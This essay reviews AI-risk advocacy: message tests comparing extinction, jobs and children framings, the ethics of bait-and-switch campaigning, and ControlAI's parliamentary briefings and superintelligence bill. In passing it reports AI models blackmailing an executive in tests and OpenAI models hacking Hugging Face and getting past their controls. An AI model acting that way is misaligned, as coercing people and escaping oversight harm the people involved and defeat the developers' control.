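The reader who compared AI risk to evangelism thought that speakers who won't change their own beliefs have no right to expect others to change theirs. Another reader replied that people can change a belief only because of evidence, not as a courtesy. Both are right, and a speaker can satisfy both by treating the listener's objections as possible evidence. The LessWrong author's guide tells speakers to consider whether they are wrong about the listener or about which words to use, but not whether they are wrong about AI. One commenter went further and supposed that people who see practically no risk are mostly moved by unconscious motives, which is how Häggström's friends treat him. Someone answered with the case of an open-minded philosophy professor who had many specific doubts and had spent a career listening to clever people argue for strange things.

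The professor's caution is sensible. People who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field will eventually hear a brilliant case for something false, and they are right not to believe a claim merely because they can't refute it. This caution matters more now that a chatbot can beat champion debaters on whichever side its owner chooses. Colin would learn very little about AI from losing an argument to a chatbot, and more if Ruth told him which of her claims he could look up and let him check them without her.

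## Message tests: whether to lead with extinction or with jobs and children

A campaign that prints leaflets or buys advertisements has to choose one opening for thousands of strangers, because it can't ask each reader what worries them. Several groups have tested openings on samples of the public, and warnings of extinction came last in the two largest tests. Some advocates conclude that campaigns should start with jobs or children and bring up extinction later, if at all.

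### How 1,063 Americans ranked 18 messages

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

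Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk did worst.

The ranking comes from best-worst scaling, which pollsters also call MaxDiff:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picks the most compelling and the least compelling.
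2. The respondent does this 15 times. That makes 60 places for 18 messages, so each message appears about 3.3 times per person.
3. Across the whole sample, each message appears about 3,540 times, and any two particular messages appear side by side about 625 times.
4. In the simplest kind of scoring, researchers take the number of times people picked a message as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared.

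A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.17. With the counts reversed, it would score about −0.17. A score of zero means that people picked the message equally often as best and as worst.

Pollsters like forced-choice questions because people are generous when they rate messages one at a time. If respondents give nearly every message four out of five, a campaigner learns little. Making them choose separates messages they like almost equally.

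### Why a message can come last and still work

Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero. Some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive.

Suppose four messages would raise the share of people who sign a petition by 12, 10, 9 and 8 percentage points. People who judge the messages correctly will always pick the first as best and the last as worst. They would make the same choices if the last message had no effect or put people off signing. A campaigner can therefore use the method to decide which message to prefer, but not to find out whether the worst one is useless.

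Respondents in the study were also only predicting what would move them, and none of them signed anything. People may call a message compelling mainly because they already agree with it. Gallup found that most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so telling them this may win a best-worst test without changing anyone's mind. An unfamiliar claim can seem odd and still teach people something. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which unlike this study had a control group, found that headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it.

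An average can also hide a minority. If 5% of American adults, about 13 million people, found extinction the most compelling message and everyone else found it the least compelling, it would finish last by a long way. A campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers should still care more about those 13 million people than about the average. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that warnings of extinction moved people already active in AI safety, but think such people are unusual.

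With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also lower a theme's score. A line about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" did this to the mental health theme, which scored about zero without it. The same could have happened to extinction, though its score was lower. Extinction also ranked last less consistently than the paper's abstract suggests. It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

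In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about work but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the theme that tests best, may therefore be the one people feel most strongly about but are least inclined to petition anyone over.

### Do reminders of death put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. The first comes from terror management theory, according to which people reminded of their own death defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. On this account, a slogan such as "everyone dies" catches people's attention and then makes them dismiss the message.

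The research behind this theory has not held up well. In one classic experiment, American students who had written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. Many Labs 4, a project published in 2022, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the result, with or without advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory dispute the project's analysis, but the failed replication makes the effect a poor reason for a campaigner to drop a message.

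The theory that reminders of death make people turn away also fits the ranking poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are about death too, yet they beat messages about inequality and mental health. Focus groups discussing children kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots, so if the theory were right, the children theme should have done worse.

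The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. This may be why superintelligence feels distant to them, but a message could avoid this problem by giving a date.

The third reason, which fits the results best, is that people engage more with things that touch their own lives. Many people have a job or a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the objection that the 1983 television film *The Day After* roused Americans about nuclear war, which also hadn't happened. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

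That answer suggests that the lack of an identifiable victim weakens messages about extinction more than the lack of a precedent does. Extinction would have eight billion victims, but accounts of it usually name none of them. In another test of stories about AI, the most compelling one described an invented future event in which a nerve agent designed by AI harmed one identifiable person. The other stories came from real news reports.

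A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely, so they have little reason to sign a petition about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls showing that most people do think this. They also acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three psychological mechanisms operates in messages about AI.

### A British trial with a different winner

Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people. A technology founder's essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), gives some of the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, though these scores are not percentages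 of people who acted. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation during the trial, which makes it better evidence about action than a ranking alone would be.

Extinction came last in both tests, but the other results had little in common. The environment came first in Britain but was not among the six themes in the American study, and the British trial did not test harm to children as a separate argument. Job losses came first in one country and far from the top in the other. To interpret a first-place result, campaigners need to know which other themes were tested.

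The lab also studies climate campaigns and has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, so some readers may distrust a result that favors the environmental message. It registered its plans in advance, which limits how much anyone could have adjusted the analysis to favor a particular result. The lab had warned in a funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it.

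The essay argues that real-world events support the trial's result. PauseAI, a volunteer movement against the development of superintelligence, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, while a petition in one Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes far less time than marching, and the townspeople were asking for something that local officials could grant. The result might have been much the same if both groups had shared the same concern.

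The essay also reports that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, according to the Seismic Foundation. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for that foundation, describe the same concern as steady at around 60%. The figures probably come from different questions, and neither result fits well with a claim that warnings have backfired.

The dangers people worry about most can also differ from those they are most willing to act on. *Persuasion with precision*, by the consultancy Teneo, reports that the British public worries more about safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control than about job losses. Teneo tested arguments in favour of AI, and only one measurably changed opinion, raising support from 45% to 56%.

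### Small shifts in P(doom)

The tests so far compared messages to find the strongest. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested whether any argument changed people's estimates of the danger, or P(doom). Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. Respondents gave their P(doom), read one of eleven arguments and then gave it again.

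In the main poll of 500 people, 20% (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the numbers of rises and falls in about one poll in fifteen. Some of the movement was certainly noise. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, presumably because they had trouble selecting the same value twice.

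One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. This casts doubt on any test that relies on what respondents call compelling, including best-worst scaling.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst. That surprised AI Impacts, since campaigners use it constantly, but a reader offered a good explanation. Respondents read that experts put a substantial chance, such as 5%, on human extinction, but their own initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who thinks the risk is 24% has reason to worry less after hearing that experts say 5%. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such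 as people misusing powerful tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about a hostile new kind of agent ranked lower.

Counterarguments seemed to matter more than anything else in the polls. In the first poll, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument. Of the 40 people who took it, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later polls, estimates rose on average. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the first sample was small and nobody randomly assigned the objections within a single poll. If the effect is real, it is awkward for honest campaigners, because printing the other side's case may lower estimates more than their own case raises them. A reader suggested printing a reply under each objection, which would be fairer than leaving the objections out.

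### Reading about doom, with and without a comparison

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported a far larger effect by asking a different question. He had 100 Americans spend about three minutes reading one of four texts about catastrophic risk, then asked how the reading had changed their concern. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned, and about as many said they supported federal regulation more.

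Wilson didn't measure people's concern beforehand. He asked them to report a change right after they had read something, which encourages them to say there was one. Twenty of the hundred were his friends and relatives, who by his own account had heard him talk about AI risk for months. His study, like the survey at Soares's Harvard talk, had no control group. A story about humanity gradually losing control scored highest and an explanation of how AI might take its goals too literally scored lowest, but differences that large would occur fairly often by chance (p = 0.18). Wilson calls it a "definitive finding" that outreach works. The AI Impacts result, in which 65% of people didn't change their views, is a better guide to the effect of a few minutes' reading.

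Longer texts may change views more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages about AI to test whether describing it in human terms changes readers' views. The human terms made little difference. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet containing excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and a report on tests in which AI models blackmailed an executive. Of 100 people, 97 passed the comprehension test.

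Those 97 readers came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues measure evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. For this change it was about 147,000 to one. Readers also seemed less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37 to one. The evidence on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control was inconclusive, although much of the packet was about that risk.

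The result on testing is weaker than it looks. Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after the reading, so part of the change could come from the questions. They could have addressed this by comparing the 97 Doomsday readers with the hundreds of people who read neutral texts and answered the same questions, but their Doomsday analysis looks only at the 97. The finding on AI's overall effect on society is more reliable because that question was identical both times. It suggests that frightening material may leave readers gloomier about AI in general without convincing them of the specific danger the writer had in mind.

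### A real incident made the warnings plausible

All the fieldwork for these tests was done before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The opinion research firm Engagious was in the middle of a study at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in late July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script to show which sentences they like.

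The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the citations with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and people stopped treating the warnings about future dangers as fearmongering.

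The August script followed an order that Engagious now recommends: current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then Hugging Face, then AI as a threat to humanity, and finally specific rules. Engagious had expected that starting with familiar problems would earn enough credibility to make the catastrophic ones believable. That didn't work in July, at least among conservatives, and the real case of Hugging Face seems to be why it worked in August.

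This evidence is only suggestive. Engagious also made other changes, including an open admission in the script that the subject sounded like science fiction, and the August groups met after several more weeks of news. Engagious does not report how many people took part or who paid for the work. Participants may also have read too much into the incident. It is good evidence that AI systems can pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't intend and get past their controls, but not that such a system could kill everyone.

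Experts' warnings have done poorly in three different tests. They came last in the AI Impacts polls, they failed with conservatives in July, and in the best-worst study appeals to consensus did worse than plain statements of risk. Open letters depend almost entirely on who signs them, so campaigners who want to persuade conservatives may do better citing an incident that listeners can look up.

| Study | Sample | Control group | What researchers measured | Result |
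|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | None | Which of 18 messages people found most and least compelling | Jobs first, children second, extinction last |
| Social Change Lab, as reported in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* | 3,467 British adults | Random assignment, comparing 11 harms | Willingness to act | Environment 100, jobs 58, extinction 14 |
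| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | One decoy argument, about music | P(doom) before and after | Average rise of about 1.3%; falls when objections were included |
| Wilson | 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family | None | People's own account of how they had changed | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday group | 97 Americans | None in this analysis | Views before and after | More negative about AI's effect on society; loss of control inconclusive |
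| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups, number not given | None | Reactions to scripts | A real incident made catastrophe plausible |

The tests suggest that leading with extinction works poorly on people who know nothing about the subject, but they give no good reason to think that mentioning it does harm. The newest test offers weak evidence that the disadvantage may be shrinking now that campaigners can point to a real event.

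### The case for meeting people where they are

Even if jobs make a better opening, a campaigner whose real fear is extinction has to ask whether it would be honest to use them. Trippenbach and colleagues think nearer harms can lead to rules that also cover the largest dangers. Their argument runs like this:

1. Politicians will resist the AI industry only if many voters care about AI.
2. Voters care most about harms that are close to them.
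3. Anger about those harms produces laws that require, for example, safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.
4. The same tests and audits can later catch more dangerous systems.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the case of Molly Russell as a precedent. A coroner found that harmful material she had seen online contributed to the British teenager's death. The public argument moved from bad content to how companies design their platforms, and the Online Safety Act that followed covers much more than the case that prompted it. Ministers have kept adding to the Act, and child safety has enough cross-party support to protect it from repeal.

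Nobody was deceived. Molly's father campaigned about what had happened to his daughter, and the law grew because people saw that the same fault caused other harms. But going from one kind of online harm to others under the same regulator was a fairly short step, and going from companion chatbots to superintelligence is a much longer one. The essay argues that it can be done but accepts that this is unproven. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that a campaign could stall after winning age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving any regulator the power to inspect a dangerous model.

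Step 3 is weakest for jobs, the theme that did best. All the useful laws on the list come from the debate about chatbots and suicide. People who are angry about unemployment are more likely to want retraining, wage insurance or a tax on automation, none of which would show whether a model can escape from its developers. Child safety may therefore be the more useful cause for someone worried about extinction, even though it came second.

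### A PauseAI organiser who changed his or her mind

One PauseAI organiser initially believed that people who joined for any other reason would later come to worry about extinction. Many people become vegans for the environment and later accept the moral case against eating animals, and the organiser expected concern about AI to develop the same way. Starting with other concerns also seemed more efficient, because more people would listen.

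After about a year at PauseAI, the organiser gave up the idea. The administrators of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, had agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The organiser never worked out why, but came to think that success would have taken the movement in the wrong direction. The new rule was to put extinction first in everything. PauseAI could still protest about current events, as it did when it accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, but protesters had to explain in their signs and speeches that the commitments mattered because of the risk of extinction.

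This is one person's experience with one organisation, and artists angry about copyright had no obvious reason to join a group named for its demand for a pause. But it bears on whether people will stay for the whole argument, which the message tests couldn't measure. Engagious's participants sat through the full script, from data centres to the end of humanity, whereas someone who sees a post about copyright can scroll past it and never reach the second half.

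### Bait and switch

Critics accuse campaigns that recruit people over jobs, then use their support to try to stop superintelligence, of bait and switch. A shop does this when it advertises a cheap television it doesn't mean to sell and then steers customers to an expensive one.

A campaign becomes dishonest when it uses people's support for something that the reason it gave them doesn't justify. Suppose a group collects 10,000 signatures under the heading "Protect our jobs from AI" and then tells a senator that 10,000 voters want an international ban on superintelligence. The group has misled the senator and used the signers' names for a cause they may never have heard of. Asking the senator to help displaced workers would have misled nobody, whatever the organisers privately feared most.

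Whether it is honest to lead with jobs depends on what the campaigner wants. People in Engagious's July groups, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, favoured six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an off switch for use in a crisis. A campaigner who wants those rules can argue for them openly on grounds that voters already accept, without changing the argument later. Job losses might also justify slowing AI down or sharing out its profits, but a worldwide halt would put inspectors in every country's data centres, and hardly anyone would accept that for the sake of employment. Only the case about extinction supports a demand that large, so people need to have heard that case before they sign up.

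Some defenses of the gentler approach are worrying. The essay says, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones," meaning that people can help a cause without sharing its beliefs. That is true of any coalition whose members know what the others want, but it is a poor principle for recruiting the public, who can't judge whether they are useful to a plan that nobody has shown them.

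### Applying the four tests

A campaigner can sincerely warn about jobs if she believes that AI threatens them, as most people who fear extinction do. But if she expects everyone to be dead within five years, she can't sincerely warn parents about their toddler's career prospects, because she would be giving them a reason she thinks is irrelevant.

Openness is harder to satisfy. An organisation needn't mention extinction in its first sentence, since doctors and teachers also start with what people can follow. But it needs to state its main aim where supporters will see it before they give money or a signature, on the leaflet itself rather than three clicks into a website. One line would do: "We campaign on jobs, and we also want to stop companies building AI that nobody can control." Some people will put the leaflet down when they read that, but they would have had grounds to complain if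 they had found out after giving their support.

Messages about jobs and children respect listeners' judgement because they can check the claims. A lorry driver can look up how many self-driving lorries are on the road, and a parent can read a teenager's chats, whereas neither can check a claim about superintelligence. But what they find is evidence only about jobs or chatbots, so it doesn't help them decide whether to support a halt if the campaign then asks for one.

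The consequences depend largely on whether narrow laws grow into broader ones, and nobody knows that yet. One problem is easier to foresee, because *From Catastrophic to Concrete* publicly advises communicators to start with everyday harms and turn the resulting pressure into rules that also cover extinction. Industry lobbyists can quote that advice whenever a child-safety bill comes up, as opponents of climate policy quoted Schneider, and say that the parents behind the bill are a front for people who think the world is ending. Bereaved families who have never thought about superintelligence would then have to prove that they are sincere.

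## ControlAI: briefing lawmakers and paying for reach

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, makes its case directly to lawmakers. The statement it asks them to sign uses the word "extinction" in its first sentence, contrary to the advice drawn from message tests.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), argues that governments won't accept the downsides of stopping superintelligence until they understand the danger, and that most politicians have never heard of it. ControlAI therefore tries to meet every relevant politician, explain the risk, make a specific request and follow up. About three of its 9 to 15 staff do this in the British Parliament.

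### From a cold email to a signature

The team had no contacts in Parliament when it started in late 2024, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, who leads this work. She first looked for lawmakers interested in AI, but that was slow, so she began emailing the rest as well, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), she advises campaigners to follow up relentlessly, because silence usually means a full inbox, and to end each meeting by asking who else might be interested.

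A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. In the first batch of briefings, 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots such as ChatGPT for small tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so nobody in the office has time to study the subject. Lawmakers welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions". Many assumed that if an AI system deceives its users, an engineer must have programmed it to.

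García Martínez avoids telling lawmakers on her own authority that AI could cause extinction. They would ask how, and she doesn't think a campaign group's adviser has the standing to convince them. Instead, she cites the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its signatories. Appeals to experts did worst in the AI Impacts polls, but an MP, unlike a poll respondent, can use them with journalists, repeating what Nobel laureates have said without having to defend the claim personally.

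The next step is for the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's statement, which is easier to agree with than it looks. The first sentence states that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. Even a lawmaker who thinks they are wrong can agree that they did. In the last sentence, signers ask the government to keep its existing promise of binding regulation. The boldest claim, made between these two sentences, is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". A lawmaker who thinks there is a 20% chance of that should want the statement to use "could" instead of "would".

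### How many lawmakers signed

These totals all come from ControlAI, its supporters or news reports about the campaign.

| Date | Briefed so far | UK supporters | Share who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 UK parliamentarians | Not given | 1 in 3 |
| December 2025 | Not given | Over 100 | Not given |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in all countries, plus over 90 US congressional offices | Over 110 | About 1 in 2 |
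| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 UK meetings | 125 | 48.5% |
| July 2026 | Not given | Over 125 | Not given |

The American figure mostly reflects meetings with staff. By May, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress themselves. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and hearings on superintelligence followed.

The May figures come from an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza. If 48.5% of 160 meetings produced a signature, that accounts for about 78 of the 125 supporters, so more than a third probably signed by email or before their meeting began. If one in three of the first 70 people signed, the rate among later ones must have been closer to 60%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but supporters had also begun introducing their colleagues, who were likely to be sympathetic already.

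García Martínez describes slow progress to about ten supporters, steady growth to 40 or 50, and then faster growth as MPs saw colleagues take part. In February 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". That may be true of speeches and articles, but growth in signatures slowed. If one in three of the first 70 lawmakers signed, the campaign had about 23 supporters in May 2025. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* put the total above 100 by December, a gain of about 11 a month. Over the next five months the campaign gained at most five a month. It may have run short of easy recruits, or its staff may have turned to drafting legislation.

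### Is that fast?

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and calls it among the fastest and most resource-efficient that its authors found. The two authors are not independent of ControlAI. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, that some ControlAI staff helped to found it, and that they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on a draft.

ControlAI's ranking among campaigns depends on which supporters are counted. Of its 125 supporters, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost evenly between MPs and members of the House of Lords. ControlAI therefore gained about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 7% of the House of Commons. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected 412 MPs'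 signatures in three and a half years, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act.

Those campaigns had large advantages. A wealthy donor chaired the People's Pledge, Boris Johnson joined within ten days, and most voters already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask had a coalition of over 100 organisations. ControlAI had three people and a subject that most MPs had never considered. It still recruited about 70 MPs and peers a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza considers the closest match. That pace is impressive, but it does not clearly support the assessment's conclusion that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, because nobody knows how many signatures it takes to change a policy.

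The AI industry also meets more powerful politicians than ControlAI does. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, who can embarrass a government but seldom write its bills.

### What 10,000 emails achieved

ControlAI also gives the public a tool for emailing their representatives. British subscribers to its mailing list have sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza credits these with about five to ten supporters. That is roughly one supporter per 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for every two briefings.

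The gap is smaller when measured in hours. Three staff worked for 16 months to get 125 signatures, which is about eight working days, or 60 hours, per signature. If a constituent needs three minutes to send a prepared email, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take 50 to 100 hours. ControlAI pays only for the staff's hours, so emails may be good value for the organisation but a poor use of its supporters' time.

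Counting signatures probably undervalues the emails, though. García Martínez thinks they made the problem more prominent for MPs, which helped her get meetings. They may also work better in greater numbers, since about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask. The figure also leaves out people who write their own letters or visit their representative, as PauseAI's volunteers do.

### From signatures to a bill

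Once supporters have signed, ControlAI wants them to speak in public and then act in Parliament. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who supports the campaign, spoke publicly in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that could extinguish humanity, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban.

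The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. In the first, Lord Fairfax urged ministers to protect the country from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction", and feared that they had perhaps five years to do it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The second was about an international moratorium. One speaker recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit for research on human embryos before science made one necessary (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In February, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence. A government whip replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

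On March 18 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened severe harm, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure. ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the amendment could give superintelligence its first legal definition. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

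Sobel went further on September 8 by introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had written it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as the group discloses in *UK ASI Draft Bill*. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligent systems a crime, restrict the work that leads up to them, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it.

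The government refused to back the bill, saying it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and this one's second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was not due until November 13. But the government is exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). In November another supporter, Ben Lake, was preparing to lead what *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first Commons debate on the subject.

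After two years of work, ControlAI has signatures, debates and a draft law, but Britain still has no law against building superintelligence. Not all the signatures are for a ban, since the original statement calls only for binding regulation. There were 93 supporters at Westminster in May and just over 70 names on the September letter, and the two lists may include different people.

Supporters don't agree on what winning would mean. Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*) that Britain was "being left behind" in AI development. She defined success as official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails and serious investment in Britain's own AI. This is close to the competitive reaction Karnofsky feared warnings would provoke.

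### What would have happened without the campaign

ControlAI wrote the bill and helped to write the amendment, so neither text would exist without it. The January debates and the amendment came months before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, so that incident can't have caused them.

The rest is harder to credit to ControlAI. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI before the first briefing. García Martínez herself says that sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI's progress helped ControlAI gain access to lawmakers. In September, Parliament's joint committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI law for its own reasons, as reported in The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

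In the United States, an incident can quickly lead to a bill. On July 23, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress in response to an incident OpenAI had disclosed about two days earlier, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), published by Lieu's office. Lieu had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI briefed anyone. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). ControlAI says it is working with legislators abroad on similar bans, but Sanders had already been campaigning against the AI companies.

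Without ControlAI, Parliament would probably still have argued about AI rules in 2026, but a bill to ban superintelligence would probably have taken longer to reach it. ControlAI could test its influence more cheaply than most campaigns could test theirs. It could email newly elected lawmakers in random order and check, six months later, whether those it had emailed early mentioned superintelligence more often than those it had not yet emailed.

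### Should campaigners say "extinction" to a politician?

Before the campaign, ControlAI showed its statement to several MPs and staffers, who all told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She almost believed them, but kept the word because she thought it was what the experts had said and that she shouldn't soften it. Over 100 lawmakers then signed the statement.

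That disproves the prediction that nobody would sign. It doesn't show that candour works better than a milder message, because ControlAI never offered a milder statement to a comparable group of MPs. Perhaps 250 would have signed a text about "serious risks from advanced AI". But the government would have learned less from those signatures, and a lawmaker who signed because they feared deepfakes would have had little reason to support a ban on superintelligence.

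The case for a milder version is that politicians can take on only a few contentious issues at once and dislike sounding like cranks. A minister who won't discuss extinction may still accept compulsory testing, which would help if the danger turns out to be real. García Martínez accepts compromise on policy, and tells campaigners to protect the essential parts of a proposal and not to lose all of it by insisting on a minor detail. But she won't change the reasons she gives, because lawmakers from different parties talk to each other and will find out if a campaigner tells each of them something different. She expected to need different approaches for Labour and the Conservatives, but found that a lawmaker's background mattered more than their party.

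ControlAI's language becomes milder as it gets closer to law. The bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security, and Sobel's speech introducing it was about sovereignty and a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". This makes legal sense, since a court can't easily decide whether a system might kill everyone. The milder language isn't deceptive, because ControlAI states its larger fear, extinction, at the top of its website and in the statement that supporters sign.

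ControlAI's homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, opens by claiming that top experts "say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement called for giving the risk from AI the same kind of priority as nuclear war, but it did not say that the two risks are equally large. Other leading experts reject the claim altogether. MPs can read in *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, that there is continuing disagreement over what the risks are and how likely they are. García Martínez says lawmakers trust people who are open about how certain they are, and the homepage would be better if ControlAI followed her advice.

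She also learned not to leave people with only "a huge problem". One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what he could do, because he could go home very aware of the problem and still not know how to act on it. She now brings up possible next steps earlier. She also advises accepting coffee when an MP offers it, because a visitor who rushes through the talking points looks like a salesman.

### Saying who is behind it

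Campaigners must also decide whether to put their name on their work. A politician may prefer to present a bill as their own idea, and opponents can dismiss a bill by pointing to the campaign behind it. Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks has blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires, Fortune (2025) reported.

A forum comment on how to talk to officials in Washington, *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re*, argues that campaigners are entitled to private thoughts and plans, but that society should know who they are, who is behind what and roughly what they want. The writer argues that hiding this treats the public as an enemy, and that the public will treat campaigners the same way once it finds out. The writer suggests that a campaigner state the existential stakes, explain how the proposals fit with the official's more immediate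 concerns, and then listen without feeling obliged to convince anyone.

Sacks's accusation is a good reason to disclose more, because concealing donors makes funding a cause look like a conspiracy when it isn't one. ControlAI does fairly well on disclosure, since anyone can find out that it drafted Sobel's bill and published the letter supporting it.

### Renting an audience

ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. These figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). By early 2026 ControlAI had worked on 14 such videos. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

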